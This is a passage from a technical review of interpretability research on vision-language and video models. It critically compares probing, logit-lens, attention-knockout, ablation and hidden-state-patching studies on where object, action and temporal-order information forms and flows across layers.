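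"Never encoded" is too strong for camera motion, though. The two columns have different guessing rates, so a fairer comparison is how far each probe gets from guessing towards perfect accuracy. At the encoder, this is 23.1/50 or 46% for the direction of time, and 14.3/75 or 19% for camera motion. At layer 26, it is 6% for the direction of time and 12% for camera motion. By this measure, camera motion is easier to decode at layer 26 than the direction of time, which was supposedly encoded well.

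The probe could also reach 73.1% at the encoder by comparing the time steps itself, even if the encoder doesn't represent their order. For the encoder and projector, the researchers averaged the patches at each time step and gave the probe all the time steps in order, with separate weights for each. If a glass is 20% full at the first step and 80% full at the last, a probe that subtracts the first value from the last gets +60, or −60 for the reversed clip. The encoder only has to represent how full the glass is at each step. Han and colleagues' classifier, which pools all the patches into one vector, did no better than guessing with this encoder. They used different clips, but the different inputs to the classifiers probably explain much of the gap.

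In the language model, the REVEAL probes used a single vector, the hidden state of the last video token, which can draw on all the earlier ones. The researchers accept that these results aren't directly comparable with those for the encoder, and they base their argument on the fall from 67.9% at layer 9 to 51.4% at layer 18. That fall is much too large to be chance, because with 400 test videos a probe that only guessed would nearly always score between 45 and 55%.

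They found a different kind of evidence for overrides by changing the prompt. They replaced the video with random noise and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities. The divergence was 1.98 with a neutral prompt but only 0.10 with a prompt that implied an answer, so in the second case the video had almost no influence on the reply. This is strong evidence that wording can outweigh the video, but it doesn't show that the model also overrides information about the direction of time under the neutral prompt used for the probes, "Describe what is happening in this video."

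### Losses before the language model

Han and colleagues found that information about the direction of time can already become hard to decode inside the vision encoder. They studied InternVideo2, an encoder that compares frames. It first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of videos and then, in a stage called language alignment, learned to match videos and images with their descriptions. A classifier trained on the encoder's output told forward clips from reversed ones with 81.1% accuracy after the first stage and 49.5% after the second. People scored 89.2% on the same test.

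Training on descriptions may do little to make an encoder keep the direction of time, since "a person opens a door" often fits most frames of the reversed clip too. Classifiers could still detect the direction well from the aligned encoder's middle layers, and their accuracy dropped sharply only after layer 25. In a version with six times as many parameters, accuracy at the final layer was also close to chance.

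The projector, which comes next, could also lose information about order. The encoder produced 16 time steps with 16 × 16 patches each, or 4,096 vectors, and the projector reduced these to 256 or 1,024 video tokens. Han and colleagues compared three projector designs. A Q-Former uses a fixed number of learned queries that each gather information from the whole video. The other two designs average neighbouring vectors and pass the results through a small two-layer network. With 256 tokens, one keeps all 16 time steps and reduces each to 4 × 4 patches, while the other keeps 8 × 8 patches per step but only 4 time steps.

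For each design, they trained the projector and adapted the language model to classify clips as running forwards or backwards, leaving the encoder unchanged. The table shows accuracy in percent with 256 and 1,024 tokens.

| Projector | Encoder before language alignment | Encoder after language alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | Near 50 / near 50 | Near 50 / near 50 |
| Fewer time steps | 78.8 / 91.8 | 63.9 / 70.3 |
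| All time steps | 92.0 / 95.1 | 68.2 / 73.1 |

The comparison at 256 tokens is the most informative, because both averaging designs pass on the same number of vectors. Keeping the time steps separate added 13 points with the original encoder. The failure of the Q-Former shows that a projector can stop the language model from using information that the encoder provides. Han and colleagues also support this point by comparing the 81.1% with the 50.0% of a finished model, InternVideo2VL. This is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison of projectors, because InternVideo2VL contains the aligned encoder, for which the classifier scored only 49.5%.

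A good encoder and projector weren't enough either. The researchers combined the original encoder and the projector that keeps all time steps with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, and trained the combination on about a million general examples. It scored 50.7% on the direction of time. When they added training examples that asked about direction, it scored 98.1%, well above the human result. The last layers of a language model can therefore preserve the direction of time through to the answer if training rewards it.

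### Whether the information is gone

A failed probe is weak evidence of loss, because a language model may learn to use information that a classifier can't decode. A classifier on the aligned encoder's output did no better than guessing, yet a language model reached 73.1% from the same output. Han and colleagues write that alignment probably makes the information "more implicit", and they don't claim that it disappears. A classifier may also decode information that a language model doesn't learn to use. In the original encoder, the classifier was nearly as accurate as people by layer 15, but a language model given vectors from the early layers stayed close to guessing, and its accuracy rose sharply only with those from layer 25.

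REVEAL's linear probe would also miss the direction of time if the model stored it nonlinearly. For example, forward clips might give the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and reversed clips (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The direction then depends on whether the two entries have the same sign, and no straight line separates the two groups. REVEAL argues that the same kind of probe succeeds in early layers and fails in late ones, so the information has at least become less accessible. This supports that weaker claim, but doesn't show that the information is lost. REVEAL suggests trying a small nonlinear probe next, but a failure there wouldn't settle the matter, because the classifier that failed on the aligned encoder was already nonlinear.

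Information can also move to another position. The REVEAL probe does no better than guessing at the last video token by layer 18. In the same model, Shi and colleagues found that the question's words draw on the frames mainly around layer 15, and that the model can do without the frames from layer 20 onwards. The difference that Shin and colleagues measured at the prompt's last token is largest at layer 20. The most plausible explanation is that the question's words and the prompt's last token hold the information by then, so the model no longer needs to keep it in the video tokens.

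REVEAL argues against this explanation because the last video token can attend to the whole video. But the question's words can also attend to it, and REVEAL didn't probe them. Training the same probe on the question's words and on the last token of the prompt would test the explanation directly.

The decline at the last token could instead be compression. At layer 20 the last token may carry details about what moved where, but by the final layer it needs only enough information to choose between "yes" and "no". A small difference between two vectors is enough for that if it points in the right direction. Shin and colleagues could respond with their repair and with the clip in which later layers overturned the right answer. The clip is evidence against harmless compression, which would have preserved the answer, but it is only one example.

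Testa and colleagues compared the probabilities of a correct and a false description at every layer. In the pairs about time that the models got wrong, the correct description was more probable at first, and the false one became more probable only in the late layers, around layer 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This model's errors about space showed a similar reversal, with the correct description more probable around layers 22 to 25 but not at the end. Late reversals may therefore not be specific to time.

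The models' preference for certain time expressions is another possible explanation. Without seeing the video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the correct description in 82% of the pairs marked by "before" but in only 42% of those marked by "after". If the late layers add such preferences, they could overturn a correct answer while leaving the information from the video intact. That would be an override in REVEAL's sense, and strengthening the video's contribution might still help, as it did for the model that leans towards "yes".

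Separating Shin and colleagues' pairs of clips by outcome could help to decide between these explanations. Their curves average all 50 pairs, whether or not the model answered correctly. If the normalised difference declined just as much when the model got both directions right, the decline would be a normal part of producing an answer and couldn't explain the errors. If it declined much more when the model gave the same answer to both clips, that would support their account, although giving different answers would itself keep the two final states further apart.

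## Does a concept form at the layer where it can first be decoded?

The four views differ widely on how deep in the model a concept forms. Zhang and colleagues found that a towel's patches decode to "towel" only in about the last quarter of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's layers, whereas Krojer and colleagues could read a meaning in most image patches at layer 0. Kim and colleagues used the logit lens, as Zhang and colleagues did, on a model from the same family, and found object names among the video tokens in very early layers. The studies disagree partly because they counted different things.

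### Counting keywords among the video tokens

Kim and colleagues applied the lens to every video token at every layer of their video-trained LLaVA-NeXT-13B, using clips from the task that asks which of two actions came first. They took 19 "spatial" keywords from the questions, such as "bag", "door" and "table", and 13 "temporal" ones, such as "open", "sit" and "throw". At each layer, they counted the tokens whose top-ranked word was one of these keywords. They accepted only lowercase words in the present tense, because late layers tend to adjust a word's form to fit a sentence.

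Spatial keywords first appeared in very early layers, and temporal keywords from the middle layers onwards. Maps of the words' positions showed object words on foreground patches in early layers and action words in later layers, mostly on the remaining patches. The word "sit", for example, appeared around a seated person. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model represents objects first and then uses the leftover tokens for actions, without overwriting the objects.

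The counting method could produce this division by itself, because it counts only the top-ranked word for each token and so misses any action word that an object word outranks. If the lens gives "table" a probability of 0.5 and "put" 0.3 at one patch, the method counts only "table", although the hidden state contains evidence of both. The timing of the temporal keywords is also uncertain, because the list includes "on", "up" and "down", which are common in any English text. They may become more frequent in the middle layers simply because the lens starts to show plausible English there. Counting the same keywords in clips without the matching actions would show how much of the rise comes from the video.

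Zhang and colleagues use a much harder test, which requires the correct word to rank first at the object's own patches. Suppose a clip has 1,152 video tokens, 60 of which show a towel. At an early layer, 20 patches elsewhere decode to "floor" or "door", 3 of the towel's patches decode to "bag", and none decodes to "towel". The keyword count is 23, even if there is no bag in the clip, but the correspondence rate for "towel" is 0 out of 60. A keyword curve can therefore start to rise when only 2% of the tokens decode to keywords, many layers before the correspondence rate rises. This early rise shows that some object words can be decoded with the lens, but not that the object in question has become decodable.

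### The depths side by side

The table lists the main claims and the position where each study measured. Share of depth is the layer number divided by the total number of layers in the model.

| What the study located | Tool | Position | Model | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any readable meaning (Krojer and colleagues) | LatentLens, corrected | Image patches | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | From 0 of 60 | From 0% |
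| The object's name (Zhang and colleagues) | Logit lens | Object tokens | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | From about 40 of 60 | From 67% |
| The object's name (Zhang and colleagues) | Logit lens | Object tokens | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 25–30 of 32 | 78–94% |
| Any spatial keyword (Kim and colleagues) | Logit lens | All video tokens | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | "Very early", of 40 | No figure |
| Any temporal keyword (Kim and colleagues) | Logit lens | All video tokens | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | "Middle" onwards, of 40 | No figure |
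| A match with text features (Venhoff and colleagues) | Sparse autoencoders | Image patches | CLIP with Gemma-2-2b-it | Levels off at 18 of 26 | 69% |
| The order of frames (*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*) | Linear probe | Video tokens | Qwen3-VL-4B | Rises between 3 and 20 of 36 | 8–56% |
| Transfer between frames (Kim and colleagues) | Knockout | Video tokens | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 6–15 of 32 | 19–47% |
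| Transfer from video to question (Kim and colleagues) | Knockout | Question's words | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 6–20 of 32 | 19–63% |
| Point after which multiple-choice answers hardly need the video tokens (Gou and colleagues) | Token removal | Video tokens | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18 of 28 | 64% |
| Rise of the right answer (Kim and colleagues) | Logit lens | Last token | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | From about 20 of 32 | From 63% |
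| Largest effect of reversing the clip (Shin and colleagues) | Difference between states | Last token | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% |

The results conflict most clearly for LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Krojer and colleagues, using LatentLens, find meaning in the patches from layer 0, while Zhang and colleagues, using the logit lens, find the object's name only from about layer 40. The inputs differ, since Krojer and colleagues used photographs, but the criteria differ more. A towel patch that matches "cloth" counts as meaningful under LatentLens but fails Zhang and colleagues' stricter test, which requires the object's exact name. Both results can be correct if a patch has a recognisable meaning at the input but decodes to the exact name only in later layers.

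Most of the other rows don't conflict with these two. The knockouts show where information moves, which can happen before or after a patch decodes to a word, and the measurements at the last token concern the answer. The order of frames should also take more layers to represent than an object, because attention may first have to combine information from different frames.

However, the rows raise a problem for late formation. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the transfer of information from the video to the question's words is complete by about layer 20, and the probability of the right answer starts to rise at the last token at about the same depth. The object's patches decode to its name only from layer 25, so the question's words can't have received the concept in that form. The 13-billion-parameter model shows a similar mismatch for actions, because the transfer to the question occurs in layers 6–20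 of 40 and is largely over when the temporal keywords start to appear.

This comparison combines different questions and separately trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter model, so the five-layer gap may not be exact. But the order is the same in LLaVA-OneVision, which no longer depends much on its video tokens by the layers where they decode to object words.

### Why the logit lens favours late layers

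A concept's logit-lens score can rise in late layers just because the format of the vector changes, even if the layers add no information about the concept. Suppose a towel patch enters the language model as (4, 0) and becomes (0, 4) near the end. The model's vectors for the word "towel" in ordinary sentences change in the same way, from (3, 0) to (0, 3). In the output matrix, the row for "towel" is (0, 1) and the row for "the" is (0.5, 0). The logit lens therefore gives "towel" a score of 0 and "the" a score of 2 at the input, but scores of 4 and 0 near the end. LatentLens gives a cosine similarity of 1 with "towel" at both depths, because its references include text vectors from both.

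The output matrix is also used to predict the next word, which is why a patch showing the printed word "couch" decoded to "potato". In another case from Krojer and colleagues, the lens returned "Tomato", which correctly continued the printed text. When a towel patch decodes to "towel" in layer 27, the word could describe that patch or predict the next one, which often shows more of the same towel.

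A model can evidently describe an image even if few of its patches ever decode to suitable words through the output matrix. In three of the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the logit lens shows no clear late rise, so by that measure most patches in these models would never acquire a meaning. But two of the three use the SigLIP encoder, and the models with SigLIP or CLIP wrote reasonable captions.

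The meaning found in the early layers of these models must come from the encoder and projector, since the language model stayed fixed. Krojer and colleagues tracked how it developed during training in the model that pairs OLMo with CLIP. After 1,000 steps, 67% of patches were interpretable with LatentLens in layers 0 and 1, but only 17% were in the deeper layers. After 6,000 steps, about 75% were interpretable in both. Readable meaning therefore appeared first in the layers nearest the input, which is hard to explain if the middle-to-late layers have to create it.

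The tuned lens should reduce the problem of format through its correction for each layer:

corrected state = h + Ah + b

Krojer and colleagues fitted the correction (A and b) at each layer on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images. In the model that combines OLMo and CLIP, where the plain lens works fairly well, the correction made more patches interpretable in the early layers. The measured onset was therefore earlier, even though only the lens had changed and the hidden states were the same. In layers 24–31, however, the correction lowered interpretability by 31–44 percentage points, so the average over all layers was lower than with the plain lens.

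The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can't give a corrected estimate of the layer where a concept forms, and its failure to decode patches at early layers doesn't show that they lack meaning.

### Whether the answer needs a word-like concept

Defenders of late formation can accept all this and still argue that, because the model answers in words, it has to turn whatever a patch means at layer 0 into something its output matrix can use. The layer where that happens may be the one that matters for the answer. This is certainly true at the last token, where the model applies the output matrix, but it's still unclear whether it's also true at the patches.

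Zhang and colleagues' text injection experiment showed that a word can largely replace an object's patches. But they inserted the word at the input, about 25 layers before LLaVA-NeXT's patches decode to object names. The result fits a model that can use an object concept from the first layer at least as well as one that can use it only after the late layers produce it.

Semantic tracing of the injected word would be a useful control. At text positions, the logit lens tends to show a guess at the next word, so an injected "towel" might not decode to "towel" in the early layers either. If it didn't, a low correspondence rate in those layers would not show that the concept is missing, because the injected vector started out as the word itself and still didn't decode to it.

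Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, tested more directly whether the late processing of image tokens matters. They used single images and models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families. At a later layer, they replaced the image tokens with the same image's tokens from an earlier layer and let the model continue. For example, replacing the image tokens at layer 20 with those from layer 5 would undo 15 layers of processing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the new captions had almost the same meaning as the originals (similarity close to 1.0), however many layers of image processing were undone. When the researchers replaced the text tokens in this way instead, the similarity fell steadily as the gap between the two layers grew.

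Late image tokens do influence the caption, so replacing them could have done harm. When Ghosh and colleagues removed the image tokens from a chosen layer onwards, captions approached their normal quality only if the tokens stayed until the later layers. Earlier removal harmed single-token answers much less. Long descriptions therefore seem to need the image tokens in late layers, but not the changes that the preceding layers make to them.

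That is strong evidence against the reply, at least for images. It isn't conclusive, because the remaining layers may have done some of the processing that the replaced tokens had missed, and because some information about the image had already reached the text tokens. Inserting the tokens of an unrelated image at the same layers would show how much of the similarity comes from the text tokens.

### Moving hidden states between inputs

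A more decisive test would use pairs of clips that differ in one object or action, such as a person picking up a towel in one and a bag in the other. The experimenter would copy the hidden states of the towel's patches into the bag clip, one layer at a time, and record how often the answer changes from "bag" to "towel". A change at the input is unsurprising because copying there amounts to editing the video, so the informative result is the layer at which copying stops changing the answer. If copying changes 90 of 100 answers at layer 10 but only 5 at layer 22, the information behind most of those answers has already passed to other tokens by layer 22. A word that only becomes decodable at the patches in layer 25 comes too late to affect those answers.

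Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, ran a similar test on pairs of images that differ in one attribute, swapping the visual tokens one layer at a time and counting how often the answer changed. For simple recognition, the effect was concentrated in the first third of the layers. For reading text, locating objects and counting, it extended into the middle third. They counted any change of answer, even to one that was wrong for both images, so the test shows sensitivity to the swap more than successful transfer of a concept. *Getting to the Point* (2026) describes a compatible pattern in versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned for counting, where the visual tokens are causally important in earlier layers.

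The choice of positions matters as much as the choice of layer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) gives examples of copying the states at all positions between images that differ in colour. The answer flipped at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 18 in Qwen2-VL and layer 19 in InternVL. These numbers can't show where the colour is represented. Once every position holds its state from the run on the other image, the remaining layers repeat that run's computation, so the first word of the answer would have flipped at any layer.

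Copying only the object's patches, by contrast, can leave out relevant information. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether copying patches could transfer the left-to-right order of coloured squares. Copying the squares' patches alone did not reliably change the answer at any layer, but including the strips of background around them did. An action may likewise involve an arm, an object and the space between them, so a test on actions should copy whole frames as well as the object's box.

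A copied token can also carry information about more than its own object. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects, without a language model. Copying the token of an additional object raised the count from 1 to 2 only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying a token from a two-object image onto the same object in a one-object image also raised the count to 2. By then, the token had picked up information about the whole image.

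*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a design that can detect such side effects. Each of its 64 photographs contains two objects, one of which is recoloured from red to blue, and the model is asked about both. If an intervention transfers only the colour of the edited object, the answer about the other should stay the same. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* mirrors photographs to turn "left" into "right" and keeps only the pairs for which the model answers correctly on both versions. Suitable pairs are harder to make for actions, but playing a clip backwards could serve the same purpose for opposite actions, such as putting a jacket on and taking it off.

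Some studies have already copied hidden states between runs on video, but they varied the timing or order of the content, not the object. *SyncRA* (2026) used Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes sound as well as video. It exchanged time windows within a clip and copied the resulting states, from block 4 to the last block, into the run on the original clip. On a scale where 1 means that the answer changes fully to the one for the exchanged clip, copying the states of the video tokens in the window with the relevant cue had an effect of 0.91, compared with 0.12 for the other window. The answer drew on the cue window's states before block 36 of 48, but that limit is too late to rule out either early or late formation of the concept.

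*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* comes closer to showing when a representation forms. It kept the frames in the right order but reversed their position encodings, which lowered accuracy, and then copied in the states that enter layer 3 in a normal run. Accuracy improved by at most 0.6 points. This suggests that those states did not yet represent the order of the frames, although the reversed encodings may instead have prevented later layers from using that information. The linear probe supports the first explanation, because its accuracy was only 0.27 at layer 3 and rose across the middle layers in normal runs but not with reversed encodings. For frame order, the rise in decodability therefore probably reflects a representation that the layers build.

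Actions that depend on comparing frames seem to form at a similar depth. When Kim and colleagues blocked attention between frames after layer 16, LLaVA-NeXT-7B was hardly affected. The patches must have received nearly all the necessary information from other frames by then, about nine layers before the steep rise in Zhang and colleagues' curves.

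## Does the answer depend on the object's tokens or on the rest of the video?

Zhang and colleagues intervened on the object's tokens in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. When they replaced the tokens at the input, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT models lost 82 to 83% of their correct answers to open questions. When they left the tokens in place but blocked the last token from attending to them in every layer (an attention knockout), accuracy fell by only 29 to 32 percentage points. Blocking the last token's attention to everything except the object lowered accuracy by 97 to 99 points.

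The ablation suggests that the answer depends on the object, while the knockout suggests that it depends mostly on everything else. But one of the knockout's two masks is much larger than the other and may have hidden the question as well as the video.

### The knockout at different depths

The researchers applied each mask in five windows of layers and then in all layers at once. In the first version of the paper, the middle-to-late window is layers 15 to 25 of 32. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first for the image-trained model and then for the video-trained one.

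| Layers with the mask | Object | Object and two rings | All except the object | All except the object and two rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 19 / 25 | 23 / 25 | 82 / 49 | 83 / 46 |
| Early-to-middle | 20 / 26 | 23 / 26 | 99 / 91 | 97 / 90 |
| Middle | 24 / 27 | 26 / 31 | 89 / 89 | 86 / 83 |
| Middle-to-late | 25 / 30 | 28 / 33 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 87 |
| Late | 23 / 27 | 26 / 32 | 44 / 62 | 39 / 52 |
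| All | 29 / 32 | 39 / 42 | 99 / 97 | 97 / 92 |

Zhang and colleagues explain these numbers by proposing that the model works in two stages. In the early-to-middle layers, it processes the wider context and determines how to use the object. In the middle-to-late layers, it adds the object's details.

Masking the object gives this account little support, because the resulting loss hardly changes with depth. In the image-trained model, the loss rises from 19 points in the early layers to 25 in the middle-to-late ones. If the knockout used all 641 questions, the difference is about 38 questions. Neo and colleagues found a much clearer contrast in photographs, where blocking the object alone caused no loss in layers 1 to 10 and a 12% loss in layers 15 to 24.

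Blocking any one window lowers the score by about 20 points. Blocking all of them lowers it by only 4 points more than the worst single window in the image-trained model, and 2 more in the video-trained one. If each window supplied different information about the object, blocking them all should do far more damage, so many of the same questions probably fail wherever the mask is. Some of these answers may be so unstable that any disturbance changes them. Blocking attention to an equal number of random video tokens would test this, but the knockout experiment has no such control.

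The results with the other mask fit the two stages only in the image-trained model, where the loss falls from 99 points in the early-to-middle layers to 66 in the middle-to-late ones. In the video-trained model, the loss stays between 89 and 92 points across the three middle windows. That model seems to need the other tokens just as much at the depth where, if it followed the two stages, it would have moved on to the object.

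### What the two masks separate

The object mask covers 304 tokens on average in these models. If each of the four frames has 576 tokens, the mask for the rest of the video covers about 2,000, more than six times as many. Adding two rings of neighbours to the object mask moves 269 tokens into it from the other mask. This raises the loss from masking the object by 10 points in both models, but lowers the loss from masking everything else by only 2 and 5 points.

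The masks also don't separate information about the object from information about its surroundings. Suppose a towel appears in the first frame. Attention can copy information about it to later patches of that frame, to the other three frames and to the words of the question. A mask on "everything except the object" also hides these copies. Shi and colleagues found that information about time gathers in the last frame and passes from there into the question's words, so copies of this kind are likely by the middle layers. The knockout can therefore show a large loss for the "context" even when the last token depends on information about the towel.

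Ablation at the input avoids this problem, because it removes the object's information before the language model can copy it. The matching test for the context would replace every video token except the object's. Zhang and colleagues didn't run that test, but they did replace 900 random tokens, which would be about 39% of the video and on average the same share of the object. The models then lost only 11% of their correct open answers. They can evidently still answer most questions when the missing patches are scattered, but losing the whole background could do far more harm.

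### Whether "everything else" includes the question

Zhang and colleagues define the larger mask as covering "all tokens except the object". They label it V−O in the first version, where V could stand for the video tokens, and C (for context) in the revision. Neither version makes clear whether the mask also covers the question, and they don't discuss the knockout on their project's web page.

The prompt ends with "The object is", so if the mask covers the text, the last token can attend only to the towel's patches and to itself. It can't use the question, the instructions at the start of the prompt, or even the two words before it. Almost any model would fail under these conditions, so we couldn't use the failure to judge how much the answer depends on the rest of the video.

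Neo and colleagues, whose design this experiment follows, used nearly the same wording but specified that their mask covered only visual tokens. Blocking all visual tokens except the object and one ring around it, in every layer, reduced LLaVA 1.5's performance by only 18%. The corresponding drop in the image-trained LLaVA-NeXT was 97 points. This gap is hard to attribute to video alone, since Kim and colleagues' version of LLaVA-NeXT lost almost no accuracy when they cut all direct attention from the last token to the video.

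The large losses in the early layers suggest the same thing, but blocking the question is not enough to explain them. Kim and colleagues found that blocking the last token's attention to the question in the first ten layers of a larger LLaVA-NeXT barely affected the answer. So if hiding text explains the 82-point loss in the early window, the loss probably comes from hiding text other than the question, such as the words just before the last token.

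The mask most likely included the text, but this isn't certain because Kim and colleagues listed the possible answers in their prompts, which favours the route through the question, while Zhang and colleagues used open questions. Repeating the knockout with all the text left visible would settle this. Until then, the 97 to 99 points are not good evidence that the models rely on the rest of the video.

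### Blocking one route at a time

Salazar and colleagues distinguished between the two possibilities by separately blocking three connections in all layers: from the image to the last token, from the image to the question, and from the question to the last token. They did not alter the special tokens that mark the parts of the prompt. The table shows some of their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns give accuracy in percent, and the others the change in percentage points.

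| Task | Normal | No image | Image to last token blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to last token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a drawn shape | 100.0 | 24.5 | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |
| Say where a drawn shape is | 75.8 | 27.5 | −5.5 | −49.5 | −47.2 |
| Relate two objects, simple scenes | 67.4 | 25.0 | −2.7 | −42.4 | −38.2 |
| Relate two objects, photographs | 55.2 | 30.7 | −0.9 | −26.1 | −22.7 |
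| Say where an object is, photographs | 46.4 | 25.6 | +0.3 | −21.1 | −19.6 |

For this model, hiding the entire image from the last token lowered accuracy by at most 5.5 points on any of the ten test sets. Accuracy fell by up to 47.2 points when the question was hidden from that token instead, and in four of the five rows it ended within about 4 points of the score without an image. This makes it even more likely that the near-total losses in Zhang and colleagues' experiment involve the text.

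The first row seems to conflict with another result from the same study. When Salazar and colleagues copied hidden states between images, object naming followed the image tokens directly, and LLaVA-1.5 showed the same general pattern as the other models. But when they stopped the question's words from attending to the image, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at naming shapes fell to exactly its no-image score, even though the last token could still attend to every patch.

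One possible explanation is that the question's words first take in the shape's location, and the last token then uses it to find the right patches. Because each pair of drawings showed different shapes in the same colour and position, copying the question's hidden states would transfer the same location and leave the answer unchanged, but cutting the words off from the image would remove the location. This would be a version of Zhang and colleagues' proposed two stages, with the context passing through the question. Pairs of drawings that differ in both shape and position could test this explanation.

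In Qwen3-VL-4B, no single block affected shape naming. On photographs, blocking the direct route raised accuracy by 1.4 points. A further experiment shows why the model can do without the direct route. Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of pure noise and inserted the question's hidden states from a run on the real image. The model then named all the drawn shapes correctly and 81.9% of the objects in photographs, choosing among 22 possible objects. With a black image instead of noise, it named 91.7%.

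The question's words therefore contain enough information to name the object, even though the model normally gets that information from the patches. The same could be true of the towel in a video. If so, the loss of 29 to 32 points underestimates how much LLaVA-NeXT normally uses the object's tokens, because the last token can use the question's words instead. Comparing this loss with the loss from another mask can't show which source matters more.

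### How the choice of questions affects the ablation

The loss from the ablation is inflated because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model got wrong when they covered the object with noise.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. With the object covered, it still answers 560 of those 800 correctly, so the filter discards them and keeps the other 240. Replacing the object's tokens changes 216 of the 240 answers, and the reported loss is 90%. If the replacement would have changed only 28 of the 560 discarded answers, the loss on all 800 questions would be 244/800, or about 31%. Both numbers are correct, but only the second measures how often the model depends on the object. Zhang and colleagues report how many questions were left after all their filters, but not how many this filter removed.

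The filter can also keep questions whose answers don't especially depend on the object. Some answers change after almost any disturbance, including covering the object.

The random control can detect these cases. Replacing 350 random tokens, slightly more than the object's 304, made the two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT models lose only 6.0% and 4.5% of the open answers. Few of the answers can have been that unstable, so the large loss from replacing the object's tokens shows that the location matters. The control uses the same filtered set, so it can't correct for the 560 missing questions in the example.

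### The larger models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the ablation on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and wrote that the results "closely mirror" those for the smaller models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers lost.

| Tokens replaced | Number | Image-trained, open | Image-trained, yes/no | Video-trained, open | Video-trained, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 304 | 90.8 | 70.2 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
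| Object and two rings | 573 | 94.2 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Register | 13 | 44.7 | 3.1 | 44.7 | 98.2 |
| Random | 100 | 45.7 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 70.3 |
| Random | 350 | 44.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 69.0 |
| Random | 900 | 40.1 | 3.2 | 21.7 | 70.3 |

As before, replacing the object's tokens loses more answers than replacing random ones in every column. But the controls differ greatly from those for the smaller LLaVA-NeXT models, where replacing 13 register tokens lost at most 3.4% of answers and replacing 900 random tokens lost at most 10.7%. On open questions, the image-trained 34-billion-parameter model loses 45.7% of its answers after 100 random replacements and 40.1% after 900. As with LLaVA-OneVision, missing information can't be the cause. Many of these answers may be unstable, and the filter can let questions with unstable answers through.

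The yes-or-no test on the video-trained model is less convincing and gives very weak evidence for localisation. The model lost 98.2% of its answers when 13 register tokens were replaced, more than when the object's tokens were replaced. It lost about 70% when random tokens were replaced, however many there were, so only about 19 percentage points of the object's effect depend on its location.

The video-trained model's results on open-ended questions match the earlier results most closely. The loss grows with the number of random tokens but stays far below the loss for the object. The figure for register tokens may be a copying error, because it is identical to the image-trained model's figure to two decimal places, even though the loss for 100 random tokens is 45.7% in one model and 6.9% in the other.

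Two of the four columns (image-trained with yes/no questions, and video-trained with open questions) therefore support localisation at this size. A third supports it, but with a high background loss, and the fourth hardly supports it. This is weaker than the "robust evidence" Zhang and colleagues claim. Salazar and colleagues' results for object naming held up better in larger models. In tests on photographs where the image tokens conflicted with the question's hidden states, all answers from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL matched the image tokens.

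### Changing the object instead of removing it

An average vector does not correspond to any real object, so a model may fail because its input is strange. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) avoided this in *V-SEAM* by editing photographs. They used one program to outline the relevant object and another to repaint it, for example changing its colour from red to green. They inspected the edits by hand and rejected about 10%, mostly because the edit had failed or spread beyond the object.

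Their 12,647 questions had two possible answers and concerned objects, attributes such as colour, or relations between objects. They tested LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, both with 7 billion parameters. For each question, they ran the model on both images, copied hidden states from the original run into the edited one at a single layer, and measured

gain = score of the original answer after copying − its score before copying

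Suppose the original answer scores 1 on the edited image, and copying the patches at layer 4 raises the score to 3.5, a gain of 2.5. If copying the same patches at layer 18 raises it only to 1.2, a gain of 0.2, then by layer 18 the answer no longer depends much on those patches.

Wang and colleagues concluded from these gains that both models process the image in layers 0–5, connect it with the text in layers 6–15, and then rely mainly on the question's words. Information about objects reached the text earlier (around layers 5–10) than information about attributes and relations (around layers 9–15). Much of the object detail may already have left the object's patches by the layers where Zhang and colleagues look for it.

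The yes-or-no format may have favoured this route. A question such as "Is there a dog?" includes the object's name, so the model can match that word with the image. Zhang and colleagues' open questions don't include the name, so the last token may draw on the patches for longer, as it did when Salazar and colleagues asked models to name an object.

Wang and colleagues also kept only questions where the edit changed a correct answer. If an edit turns a red car green, "no" becomes the right answer to "Is the car red?", so this filter, unlike one based on noise, selects cases where the model detected the change. It guarantees that the edit has an effect, but it doesn't determine how deep in the network the patches still matter. The selection problem therefore affects the layer results less than it affects the size of the loss in an ablation.

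The same editing tools could repaint a clip's background and leave the object unchanged, which would test the context's influence without average vectors or blocked attention. Wang and colleagues' study of attention heads suggests that this influence isn't always helpful. They disabled each head in turn by replacing its output with the average of the other heads in its layer. Heads that improved accuracy attended to the relevant object, while those that reduced it often attended to distracting parts of the background. Disabling the ten most harmful heads in LLaVA raised accuracy from 83.3 to 88.9% on questions about relations, but only from 93.4 to 94.9% on questions about objects. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose and tested the heads on the same questions.

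## Do the models represent a sequence of events or a collection of frames?

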